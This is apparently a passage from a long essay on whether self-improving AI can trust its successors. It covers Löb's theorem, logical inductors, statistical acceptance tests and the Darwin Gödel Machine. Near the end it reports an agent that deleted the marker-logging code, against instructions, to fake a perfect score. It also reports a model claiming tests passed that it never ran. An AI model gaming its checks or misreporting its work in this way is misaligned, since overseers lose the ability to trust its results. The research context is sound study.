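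A logical inductor handles self-referring sentences much as the forecaster did. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a new sentence for each day n, which amounts to "on day n, this sentence has a price below 50 cents". As n increases, the sentence's price on day n approaches 50 cents. A trader can't exploit the tiny difference between a price just above 50 cents and one just below, because its orders must change smoothly with the prices.

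The inductor also treats its own theory differently from how the 2013 agent does. For any computable limit on proof length, even one that grows enormously from day to day, the inductor comes to believe, with a probability approaching 1, that its theory has no proof of a contradiction within that day's limit. An inductor based on PA can come to trust the stronger theory ZFC in the same way, assuming that ZFC is consistent. But the probability it assigns to PA being consistent for proofs of every length stays strictly between 0 and 1 forever. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that a program could match these results by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. The inductor does better because it also learns to distrust inconsistent theories promptly, even when the shortest proof of a contradiction is very long.

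For an agent that approves a successor, it matters more whether the inductor trusts its own later conclusions. In the limit, the inductor does expect no overall change in its probabilities, but trust requires more than that. An inductor that gives φ 50% today could expect its later probability to average 50% even if it were sure that its later self would work out whether φ is true and then believe the opposite.

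Garrabrant and colleagues give today's inductor slightly imprecise information about its later probability, because exact information would make the natural requirement for trust too strong. That requirement is that if the inductor learns it will later give φ more than 90%, it should give φ at least 90% now. But φ could be "my later probability for φ is below 90%", and an inductor that learns its later probability will be above 90% should conclude that this φ is false.

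For their exact theorem, let n be today and f(n) a later day. Let Eₙ stand for the value that the inductor expects a quantity to have, judging on day n. For each day, choose a sentence φₙ, a probability pₙ and a positive margin δₙ, and define two quantities:

- Aₙ is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.
- Cₙ is 0 if the inductor's probability for φₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, and 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ. In between, it rises in a straight line.

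As n increases, the lower limit of Eₙ(Aₙ × Cₙ) − pₙ × Eₙ(Cₙ) is at least zero. This means that for any positive tolerance, there is a day after which the first term never falls short of the second by more than that tolerance. The theorem requires that a polynomial-time program can produce the sentences, probabilities and margins, that the underlying theory can describe computations, and that the later day f(n) isn't too hard to calculate.

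Suppose a controller thinks on day n that there is a 40% chance that its later self will be more than 90% confident that the inlet is safe. If we ignore the blur, the controller should assign a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% to "the inlet is safe and my later self will be confident of it". It doesn't have to know what its later self will conclude, and f(n) can be as late as day 2ⁿ, when the later self will have thought for far longer. The theorem therefore fits Vingean reflection better than the 2025 tiling theorem, whose later agent is no smarter than the earlier one. It is also the closest result so far to a formal version of "my later conclusions will be good because of how I reach them".

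The phrase "there is a day after which" is a problem because that day may not have come yet. Suppose the error today could still be five percentage points. The guarantee in the example drops from 36% to 31%, so the controller may think that its later self, when confident, is right only about 78% of the time. If the chance of later confidence had been 1% instead of 40%, the guarantee would be 0.9% minus 5%, a negative number, which guarantees nothing. A controller considering an unusual situation is likely to be in this second case.

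The theorem puts no limit on how long the error takes to become small. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one if you replace its prices on any finite number of days with any others. So a controller could rate every valve setting as perfectly safe for its first trillion days and still satisfy all their theorems. They describe their own algorithm as "ultimately impractical" and its convergence bounds as poor.

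This theorem also differs from the original question because the inductor trusts the same algorithm after more thinking, while self-improvement often means replacing the algorithm. The theorem concerns only the inductor's beliefs, since an inductor does not choose actions. Within those limits, the obstacle disappears in principle. The inductor has a general reason to rely on a more capable later self, and no relative of Löb's theorem removes that reason. However, the inductor has no assurance about a particular handover on a particular day.

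### Finite worlds and short proofs

Hibbard argued that these paradoxes come from infinite sets, and that designers can avoid them by defining AI systems with only finite sets, since our universe is finite. Löb's theorem does depend on a theory that can describe infinitely many numbers, and through them infinitely many proofs. In a world with a fixed, finite number of possible states, a program can settle any question about those states by checking each one. An agent in that world could approve its successor by checking what it would do in every state, without having to reason from "there is a proof" to "it is true".

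This is logically correct but impractical. A reservoir with 300 on-off components has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No controller can check them all, so any practical agent must use general reasoning that covers many states at once. Once that reasoning is general enough to include ordinary arithmetic, Löb's theorem applies to it again, whether or not the world is finite.

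A version of Löb's theorem still holds when proofs are limited in length, as they are for a real machine, which can only find short ones. Andrew Critch published this version in 2016. It concerns a statement φ(k) about a number k, such as "if the controller with search limit k opens the inlet, the reservoir never overflows". Let f(k) be the greatest length of proof allowed for that k. Suppose a theory proves, for every k above some starting point, that if φ(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then φ(k) is true. Critch showed that the theory then proves φ(k) itself for every k above some possibly larger starting point.

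The theory must include enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs and check them at a modest cost. The limit f(k) must also be a computable function that grows faster than any fixed multiple of the number of digits in k. This is a very mild condition. Given a general proof about all k, one gets a proof for a particular k mainly by writing the number in, which takes only seven digits for a million. As long as the limit leaves room for that and a few similar steps, the five-step proof of Löb's theorem goes through much as before. (Critch applied his theorem to pairs of programs that cooperate if each finds a short enough proof that the other will. He showed that they do cooperate once their limits are large enough, so the theorem has consequences for programs that one could actually run.)

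Limiting the length of proofs therefore doesn't remove the obstacle. A controller still can't have a single proof that short proofs can be trusted at every size, unless it can already prove that the successor's actions are safe without relying on that trust.

A limited version of Hibbard's idea does work. For one fixed limit, say 300 symbols, a theory can prove that any φ with a proof within that limit is true. The most direct way is to check whether each string of up to 300 symbols is a proof of φ. This again involves more than 10⁹⁰ cases even with an alphabet of two symbols, although cleverer arguments can be much shorter. A parent with enough resources could therefore approve a successor with a known, fixed limit. Critch's theorem does not cover sizes below its starting point or any single size. But an agent approving a whole line of successors, each with a higher limit than the last,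 needs the argument that covers every size.

So limited computation leaves the obstacle in place for agents that require proof, except when the successor has a fixed size and the parent has the resources to make a special argument for it. The logical inductor, which accepts evidence short of proof, also has limited computing power at any given time, but it learns from experience to expect that its theory will not produce a contradiction within any specified limit. Critch's theorem does not rule this out, because it restricts only what an agent can prove about its short proofs.

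### Belief in place of proof

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists often model agents in terms of what they believe or know, without mentioning proofs or probabilities. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds the obstacle in these models too. He reads the symbol □ as "the agent believes" or "the agent knows" and lists four conditions that together yield Löb's theorem:

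1. The agent can consider self-referring sentences, such as "if I believe this sentence, then φ".
2. If it believes "if φ, then ψ" and also believes φ, it believes ψ.
3. If it believes something, it believes that it believes it.
4. It believes everything that its logic proves.

The most popular logic of belief, known as KD45, satisfies the last three. It also includes the rule that an agent never believes a contradiction. This rule is part of the logic, so by condition 4 the agent believes it. The agent therefore believes "if I believe a contradiction, then it is true", because it believes the "if" part is false. If self-referring sentences are allowed, Löb's theorem applies to beliefs, so the agent must believe the contradiction, which the rule forbids. The standard logic of knowledge, S5, also fails. One of its axioms is that whatever the agent knows is true, so by Löb's theorem the agent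 knows every sentence. Ahrenbach shows that two other well-known systems fail, one by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka and one by Kraus and Lehmann, and he proposes two logics with weaker axioms that avoid the problem.

These results strengthen the defenders' claim that the difficulty isn't peculiar to mathematical proof, but they depend heavily on the first condition. The standard logics are consistent as normally used because they cannot form the self-referring sentence. Ahrenbach replies that people can think about such sentences, and that researchers already add self-reference to these logics when they study common knowledge, where everybody knows a fact, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. His first reply is reasonable, but the second is weaker because common knowledge involves a milder kind of self-reference, which produces no contradiction when added to S5. The problem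 comes from sentences that, like the liar sentence, make their own truth depend on the agent's *not* believing them, or on a conditional that has the same effect.

Reflective probabilities relax the seemingly harmless third condition. If an agent of Christiano's kind gives φ a probability above 90%, it is certain that it does so, but it can never be certain of the exact figure. When one repeats Löb's proof with probabilities, each use of the third condition loses a little precision, and the last steps need the precision that was lost. An agent can therefore keep the rest of its reasoning by giving up a very small amount of self-knowledge. The obstacle persists in full for ideal agents with all-or-nothing beliefs, but there is no longer a proof of it for agents that fall slightly short of any of the four conditions.

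### Why none of this applies directly to a trained network

A large language model falls far short of them. It can give different probabilities to two wordings of the same question, and its beliefs don't include all their own consequences. It also has no theory whose theorems it must accept. Asked for the probability that its answer will be below 50%, it may answer 30% and be wrong. The mistake doesn't spread, because nothing forces the network to draw every conclusion that follows from it. The contradictions in G, in H and in Ahrenbach's logics arise only for reasoners whose consistency rules out isolated mistakes.

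For the same reason, no result here shows that a trained network would be unable to approve a more capable successor. In 2016, Soares feared that practical reasoners would inherit the failings of the ideal they approximate, but the later mathematics gives the critics more support. Logical induction, which Soares helped discover, is an ideal that does not fail when applied to itself.

But a trained network doesn't inherit the inductor's good behaviour either. The inductor can trust its later conclusions because every polynomial-time trader can bet against its mistakes, over an unlimited number of days. Training penalizes a network's mistakes only on the examples its developers used, and only until they stop. Suppose a network overrates proposed successors whenever the proposal is long and confidently written. If an inductor had this habit, a trader could bet against it until its prices improved.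 If no training example exposed the habit, the network would keep it, and no theorem gives a date by which the habit would disappear. Someone would have to find it by checking the network's judgments against how the successors turned out.

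## Whether testing can support a long chain of changes

Checking judgments against outcomes reveals only mistakes common enough to turn up in the checks. MIRI's researchers expected a self-improving AI to change itself so many times that mistakes too rare for any test to reveal would eventually ruin it. If they were right, the critics' third premise fails, because evidence could justify each change on its own without justifying the whole series.

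### A billion changes

In a 2013 LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky described the aim as a billion successive self-modifications with no significant independent chance of a critical failure. If each change has the same small risk p of ruining the system, and the risks are independent, the chance of getting through n changes is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). With a risk of one in a billion per change, the chance of getting through a billion changes is only about 37%. In her interview with MIRI, Fallenstein gave one in 100 billion as a per-change risk low enough for a 99% chance of success.

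Testing alone is a slow way to establish such figures. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is also (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n.

| Risk per change | Chance that a billion changes all go well | Clean trials needed to show the risk is that low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | practically zero | 3 million |
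| 1 in 1 billion | 37% | 3 billion |
| 1 in 10 billion | 90% | 30 billion |
| 1 in 100 billion | 99% | 300 billion |

At one trial a second, 300 billion trials would take about 9,500 years. A million computers working in parallel would finish in three and a half days, so that many trials could be feasible if the test takes little computing. But 300 billion trials amount to running the whole billion-change chain 300 times without a failure, and each run has to resemble real conditions. Fallenstein argued in the solar system example that nobody could stage even one such run.

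Proofs seemed to keep risk from accumulating over many changes because their errors are not independent. An AI might have a 1% chance of reasoning from a false axiom, but if it uses the same axioms for every change, the whole chain shares that one risk. Yudkowsky thought the eventual solution might have this logic-like property even if it didn't use theorems.

Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into Löb's theorem, but she doubted that such reasoning was accurate enough. She asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping its values. She predicted that it would either ruin itself or stop after realizing that it couldn't reach the necessary confidence. She added that a convincing argument that the emulation would succeed without formal proofs would move her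 towards thinking that the obstacle won't matter much in practice.

### Risks that shrink

Sinick replied that the risk need not stay the same. If the first change has a 1% risk of failure, the second 0.1%, the third 0.01% and so on, the risks never add up to more than about 1.1%, however long the chain is. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed that sum, whether or not the failures are independent.

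Another commenter asked why the risks would fall and doubted that outside help could explain it. Sinick compared the AI to the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time and then grew more and more reliably, and he expected AI to become more stable in the same way by default. That is possible, since a more capable system may be better at checking changes, but the changes it proposes may also be harder to check.

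His series also requires the risk to fall very quickly, to one in 100 billion by the tenth change, the same figure as Fallenstein's. A slower decline can also keep the total risk low. If each change's risk is 1% divided by the square of its place in the chain, the total never exceeds about 1.6%. But if the risk is 1% divided by the place itself, the total reaches about 21% over a billion changes and keeps growing.

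### A score that never falls in expectation

Steinhardt said the first tool he would try was a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The wealth of a gambler who makes only fair bets is an example. He thought such methods could limit the chance of failure over extremely long periods even if every step carried a real risk. Other commenters asked him what the quantity would be.

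Fallenstein worked out a version for him in which the leader of an intergalactic civilization controls a fraction X of the universe's resources. If X ever reaches 0, the civilization is lost for good. The leader finds a strategy under which the expected value of X never falls. Because X can't exceed 1, the chance that it is above 0 at any later time is at least its expected value at that time, which is at least its value today. A civilization that starts with 99% of the resources therefore has at least a 99% chance of surviving forever. For an AI, one would replace the share of resources with a quality score that reaches 0 only in a catastrophe.

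This condition permits large risks, but not repeatedly. An AI with a score of 0.9 may accept a change that has a 10% chance of ruining it, which would reduce its score to 0, if the change otherwise raises the score to 1, because the expected score is still 0.9. Once the score is 1, the AI can't take any further risk, because its score can't rise to offset one. The chance of ruin over the whole chain is therefore at most 10%.

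Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem. It requires a good chance of never failing but gives no way to achieve one, and nobody had said what the score measures. The current probability that the AI will never fail is one score that always meets the condition, but anyone who could calculate it would already have solved the problem.

Steinhardt accepted that he might only be rephrasing the question, but he thought the new phrasing suggested methods. For example, an AI could take a risk only when it expected to learn enough to reduce later risks. He imagined a single function that combined the danger to humanity with the AI's information about the world and about what people want. The AI would act only in ways that didn't worsen the function's expected value. Yudkowsky didn't know where to start, because he couldn't see where the underlying statistical guarantees would come from.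 Testing can supply them if new cases come from the same source as the old ones, but otherwise "every context shift breaks the guarantee".

In the interview, Fallenstein granted that Steinhardt's idea is more flexible than a fixed limit on each step, but she still wanted extremely high confidence on most steps. She was right, whatever the method, because a total risk of 1% spread over a billion changes averages one in 100 billion per change. Critics would have a stronger argument if they questioned whether an agent would need to make a billion changes.

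### What counts as one change

The number of changes in a training run can vary greatly depending on whether it includes every adjustment or only decisions about replacing the model. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier by going through about 50,000 pictures 90 times in batches of 128, adjusting its numerical weights about 35,000 times. They then trained three copies with different settings for about 7,800 further adjustments each and used a statistical test to decide whether the best copy should replace the original. By its first accepted change, the classifier had gone through about 43,000 adjustments but only one decision.

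If only decisions count, a chain of model generations is short, and Christiano's estimate of "tens" of self-modifications is more realistic than a billion. Ten changes, each with a one-in-a-thousand risk, have a total risk of about 1%. This limit for each change is 100 million times looser than Fallenstein's, and about 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to support it.

Grouping changes into generations doesn't by itself make them safer, though. A hundred million adjustments with a risk of one in 100 billion each also add up to a risk of one in a thousand, so ten generations of that size carry the same total risk as a billion separate changes. But grouping allows people to test the result of each 100 million adjustments and discard it if it is bad, whereas the billion-step calculation treats every change as irreversible. What matters is therefore how many times the system passes a point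 after which nobody can go back, and a harmful change that goes unnoticed for several generations may take it past such a point without anyone deciding to allow it.

Even a single decision is too large a unit for some purposes. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) is about agents that rewrite their harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around a language model. One accepted update may alter several parts of the harness, and treating it as indivisible hides which lasting change affects later behaviour. For example, an update might add a note to the agent's memory and widen a tool's permissions. A better overall score would not show that widening the permissions was wise.

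The evidence needed also depends on whether the AI is adopting one trained network or a training procedure, a distinction Wu and colleagues make. Tests of one network are evidence about that network, not about what the same procedure will produce next time. An AI that redesigns its own training needs evidence about the procedure, which requires many training runs.

### A fixed allowance of error

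Wu and colleagues named their design after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but they replace its proofs with statistical tests and limit the total risk of error over the system's lifetime to, for example, 5%. The kth test may use 5% divided by k(k + 1), so the first gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the third about 0.42%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests the system runs. The risks form a shrinking series like Sinick's, but here they shrink because the designers require stronger evidence at each successive test.

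The test uses Steinhardt's tool. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets, say, 20% of her money on each task that the new version will do better than the old one. A win multiplies her money by 1.2, a loss multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the new version is no better on average, she can't expect a profit, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits her chance of ever reaching $40 to one in 40, or 2.5%. The system accepts its first candidate only if she reaches $40, which she would do with 21 straight wins. She must reach $120 in the second test and 2 × 10¹⁹ dollars in the billionth, but because winnings compound, 244 straight wins would be enough for the billionth.

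The martingale measures only the evidence that a change has raised a particular score.

Under the theorem, the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve the score is at most the allowance. The tests needn't be independent of one another, but the system must gather fresh evidence for each one after settling on the candidate, and the score must keep the same meaning throughout. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will find any improvements.

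This looks far too cheap beside 300 billion trials. For a simpler test that fixes the number of comparisons in advance, Wu and colleagues give a sufficient number:

n > (2/μ²) × (√log(1/α) + √log(1/β))²

Here μ is the true improvement on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the test's share of the allowance, and β is the chance of missing a real improvement. With μ = 0.05 and β = 10%, testing the first change takes about 9,500 comparisons and testing the billionth takes about 54,000, less than six times as many.

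The 3/n rule concerns how often a system fails, and a failure that happens once in 100 billion trials takes about that many trials to see. The allowance instead concerns the chance of misjudging an average, which falls very fast as comparisons accumulate. A new reservoir controller could pass the test because its average score is much better than the old one's, even if it also had a one-in-a-million chance of flooding the valley. Wu and colleagues state that their result doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses.

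The test also couldn't certify a billion improvements in practice. The score can't rise above 100%, so a billion improvements would have to average a ten-millionth of a percentage point or less. By the formula, certifying an improvement that small would take about 10²⁰ comparisons.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that approximates integrals and can change how finely it divides the interval. They ran it 2,000 times for 40 rounds each. When the program accepted any change that looked better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that made it worse. With the error allowance, no run did, although zero errors in 2,000 runs still leaves an upper limit of about 0.19% on the error rate. The final success rate was 77.7% with the allowance and 75.8% without it, but using the allowance took about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary test that allowed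 a 5% error each time also made no mistakes and needed fewer comparisons than the method did.

In simulations with noisier evidence, the allowance reduced errors from 3–4% of runs to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that made no difference. It also caused the system to miss useful changes. When the larger improvements available were worth 0.10 each, the system accepted an average of 0.3 beneficial changes per run, compared with 1.3 under the ordinary test.

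The image classifier's first change raised its accuracy on held-out pictures from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain on fresh samples, and the system rejected it. Two decisions are too few to show that testing can support a long chain of changes. In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues stopped counting several of their earlier training results as certified improvements because the statistical limits they had plotted didn't support them.

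A further theorem shows that if there is a fixed cap on the strength of evidence from any one test, and the shares of the allowance have a finite sum, the system will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes. This limit resembles the countdown of ever weaker theories in the 2013 model but is much less severe. For tests of 512 comparisons, the expected number of accepted changes is below 2⁵¹² times the allowance, which is no practical restriction. Collecting more evidence per test can also lift the cap.

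### One sample for every decision

The billion-step arithmetic assumes that each decision adds a separate risk of error. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) show that decisions based on evidence can instead share a single risk, much as proofs share their axioms. The paper's original title, *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, refers to the possibility that a change improves an agent's results on the data it has but makes the agent worse at learning from data in general.

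Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts points on a line into two classes with a polynomial and may keep raising the polynomial's degree. At degree 19 it can reproduce any labelling of 20 points, so fitting 20 points perfectly is no evidence that it will classify the next one correctly. The capacity of a family of predictors is the largest number of cases that it can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps the standard guarantee of learning, which holds for any source of data, if and only if a finite cap limits the capacity of everything its changes could lead to.

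They turn this into a rule with two gates. A new version must beat the old one on separate validation data by a set margin, and it must belong to a family of limited capacity fixed before anyone looks at those data. With high probability, the validation data then give accurate error estimates for every predictor in the family at once, in which case every accepted change is a real improvement. The agent can reuse the same data for any number of changes without weakening the guarantee.

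The rule requires a lot of validation data for large systems. Ignoring constant factors, a family with a capacity of 1,000 needs about ten million validation examples for estimates accurate to one percentage point, and standard capacity estimates for networks with billions of weights are in the billions. The rule also limits the length of the chain. If the agent starts with a 40% error rate, the best predictor in the family has a 10% error rate, and each change must lower the rate by at least one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 30 changes.

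Wang and colleagues keep one of the 2013 idealizations. Without the gates, their agent changes itself whenever it has a formal proof that the change immediately raises its utility. Even though the proof is correct, the agent can still ruin its ability to learn, because the utility is based on limited data. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety training and red-teaming, which give an agent a finite amount of correction. If the agent's capacity grows without limit, it may stop applying that correction properly to new cases.

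### How much caution costs

A rule that accepts almost no changes is safe but useless. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compares five acceptance rules on agents that rewrite their own harness. The experiments used two language models and three benchmarks of reading and programming, with five runs of 30 rounds for each combination of model and benchmark. One version of Wu and colleagues' method never accepted a change, and another accepted three in 900 rounds. A greedy rule accepted any change that scored higher on the validation sample, and on average nearly 46% of the changes it accepted were not improvements.

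Gao and colleagues' rule, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad changes among those accepted, whereas Wu and colleagues limit the chance of accepting any bad change at all. Each change that TRUST accepts increases the allowance for later tests. Of the changes it accepted, 2.8% failed to improve the agent, and final scores averaged 24.8 points above starting scores. The greedy rule still gained about 23.6 points, because later improvements made up for most of its mistakes.

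That result supports the critics as long as mistakes are recoverable, but it is less reassuring if one bad change can be fatal. With the settings Gao and colleagues used, their theorem allows up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lower the score by ten points or more. The theorem also depends on a correction for reusing validation data, and they don't yet have a way to determine how large that correction should be.

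### When conditions change

All these guarantees concern a specified source of tasks, and some are narrower still. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) certifies decisions about a fixed table of programs and tasks. Its method was applied to six recorded loops in which a small language model rewrote its own system prompt. The method reached the correct verdict in every round after reading an average of 19.4% of the table. Wang, Zhu and colleagues had to test the accepted prompts separately on fresh tasks, and found that they were better there too.

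Yudkowsky's objection about context shifts therefore still stands, but one can now quantify part of it. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that guaranteed gains add up over a series of changes if the steps' error probabilities total no more than a set limit. If the mix of tasks changes, they subtract the accumulated shift from the guarantee. For example, if an unfamiliar kind of task replaces one task in a hundred at every step, ten guaranteed gains of one point each leave no guaranteed overall gain.

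Cai and colleagues also find that their first rule can confirm improvement only up to a point, because it counts any change on tasks the agent already handles as a possible loss. For an agent that either passes or fails each task, if the rule allows a five-point change on those tasks and measurement errors add up to three points, it can't confirm any further improvement once the failure rate is down to about 7.6%. A second rule, which measures each candidate's losses, can confirm improvements beyond that point, but smaller gains may need more and more evaluation.

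Subtracting the shift works when someone can estimate it. Fallenstein preferred proof because she was thinking of cases where nobody can. In her exchange with Steinhardt, she asked how statistical checks could show that a distant descendant of today's AI, running on whole solar systems of computers, won't accidentally simulate beings that suffer. Today's tests contain nothing like that situation, so the shift may be total, leaving no guarantee.

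A proof applies in new conditions, but only as far as its assumptions hold there. Fallenstein expected an AI to prove how its code would behave on ideal hardware and to estimate the rest with probabilities. No one knows how to write a formula about code that captures whether a simulated being suffers, so proof has no clear advantage over testing in this example.

The critics have a better reply: each system in the chain can run new tests under the conditions of its own time, with its own larger resources, so nobody has to test for conditions across the solar system today. Repeated testing handles gradual shifts well, but it relies on every system in the chain continuing to test honestly, and it fails when a change causes harm only after the system has become too powerful for anyone to reverse the change.

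The statistical designs meet that last condition by keeping the test out of the system's reach. Wu and colleagues place the evaluator, the data and the record of how much allowance has been used in a protected layer that candidate changes can't rewrite. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) also freezes the underlying language model and allows changes only to a small adapter and the harness. On 52 software problems, his additions raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, though the choice of model had the largest effect.

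The system can't improve these protected tests, which is the same weakness that an unchanging checker has in Fallenstein's chain of a million AIs. The two-gate rule requires either a fixed gate or a further gate that governs changes to the first, and its designers say they haven't fully solved the resulting regress. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any change to the protected layer, because a certificate issued under the old test doesn't authorize a new test.

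## How current self-improving systems accept their changes

An acceptance test is the check that a changed system must pass before it replaces the old one. It can be a protected evaluator, a theorem, a benchmark score, or a meeting at which people review safety results. Critics of the 2013 model expected real systems to rely on evidence. By December 2026, enough self-improving systems existed to test that expectation.

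### From a theorem to a benchmark

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) has about the strictest acceptance test possible. Its initial software contains a utility function, such as expected total future reward, and axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself and whatever the designers know about the environment. *2006* (2007), an essay by Schmidhuber on the history of AI, explains that a proof searcher works systematically through pairs of a program and a candidate proof until it finds a proof that letting the program rewrite the machine would increase utility. The rewrite may even replace the proof searcher.

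The proof has to show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber concludes that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, since the machine has already proved that it isn't worth waiting for a better one. A small gain therefore can't prevent it from reaching a larger one. But he claims this only for improvements whose usefulness can be proved, which excludes a great many. The Löbian obstacle, which Fallenstein and Soares found in this machine too, is one of the reasons.

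Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a more ordinary reason in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI are beneficial. Suppose someone gives a coding agent a new tool for running tests. The tool may help or confuse the agent, depending on the task and how the agent's language model was trained. A proof would need axioms about how billions of learned weights respond to the tool, and nobody has such axioms.

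Zhang and colleagues kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proof with an experiment. Their Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The agents rewrite their own harness, but the language model never changes.

### One round of the loop

The process starts from a single simple agent with two tools, one that runs commands and one that views or overwrites whole files. Each round has five steps.

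1. A fixed selection rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, to show that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents on one of the benchmarks go on to a total of 200.
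5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The last step is surprisingly lenient. A child can join the archive with a lower score than its parent, because the score affects only its chances of becoming a parent itself. The selection rule gives each agent the weight

1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c)

where s is the share of tasks it solves and c is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves half its tasks and already has four such children gets a weight of 0.1. A childless agent that solves only 20% gets about 0.05, so the rule picks it half as often. Every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance of selection.

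The archive limits the damage from a bad change. On the benchmark SWE-bench, only 51.3% of the children could still edit code, so nearly half the changes disabled the agent that received them. Fallenstein had wanted a risk of about one in 100 billion per change. The run still succeeded, because a disabled child wastes some computing time but leaves its parent intact.

Accepting changes that lowered the score also helped the search. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A rule that required an improvement at every step, like the statistical tests of Wu and colleagues, would have rejected both and ended the line that led to that agent.

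### What the scores support

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran three reduced versions of the system for comparison. (The underlying models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are low by current standards.)

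| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always changes the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the version where the first agent made every change, no agent could get better at making changes, yet this version still achieved about three-fifths of the full gain. The remaining two-fifths is evidence that earlier improvements helped the system make later ones. This evidence is decent but not overwhelming, since the ten-point gap on Polyglot is a difference of five tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with little variation.

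The version without an archive is the closest to the 2013 picture, in which each agent builds a successor and hands over to it. It made almost no progress, for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. One poor change made all the later ones harder, and the system had no earlier agents to go back to.

The 50-task Polyglot scores also overstate the best agent's improvement. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on the whole benchmark, it solved 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent, a gain of 16.5 points rather than 24. Picking the highest of many scores on the same 50 tasks favours agents that suit those tasks, which probably explains much of the difference.

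Some of the improvements carried over to new conditions. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, against 19.0% for the first agent. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development. The best Polyglot agent's improvements transferred less well. When two other models replaced the one used in its evaluation, it beat the first agent by only a little over one point with each. Zhang and colleagues also take these results as a sign that the improvements generalize, which seems to overstate such small gains.

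### A perfect score for the wrong reason

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the system work on a fault in its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When given a very long text, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary prose without calling the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, though it had not run any.

To detect imitated tool use, the researchers made the agent's software record a special marker whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own prose, the model was imitating tool use. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn one point for avoiding such imitation and one for using real tools throughout.

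In 150 rounds, the system produced two notable agents. One scored 1.67, and its lineage had actually reduced the problem. The other scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector could no longer find any. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible.

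The loop ranked agents by score, so it could only place the agent that cheated above the honest one. Zhang and colleagues recognized the cheating because they knew what the score was meant to measure.

Proof would not have helped here, because removing the markers does raise the score. A Gödel machine with this score as its utility function and accurate axioms about the detector could prove that the rewrite was useful and would then make it. The fault is in the measure, and neither kind of acceptance test checks it. This is evidence that a stricter standard of justification would not by itself make self-modification safe.

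The experiment also relied on human judgment in other ways. The o1 model saw the official hidden tests when it proposed improvements, so an agent could in principle have received the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this. They also ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit.

### Systems that rewrite their own method of improvement

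The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself only if the skills its benchmark measures also help it modify itself. That is plausible for coding, because changing one's own code is a coding task. It doesn't hold in other domains. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of poetry, where learning to write better poems doesn't make an agent better at rewriting its program.

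Using a second system to improve the part that proposes changes would lead to the same kind of regress as the two-gate rule. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by putting everything into one editable program, called a hyperagent. It contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent receives little more than the location of the code, the past results and the number of rounds left.

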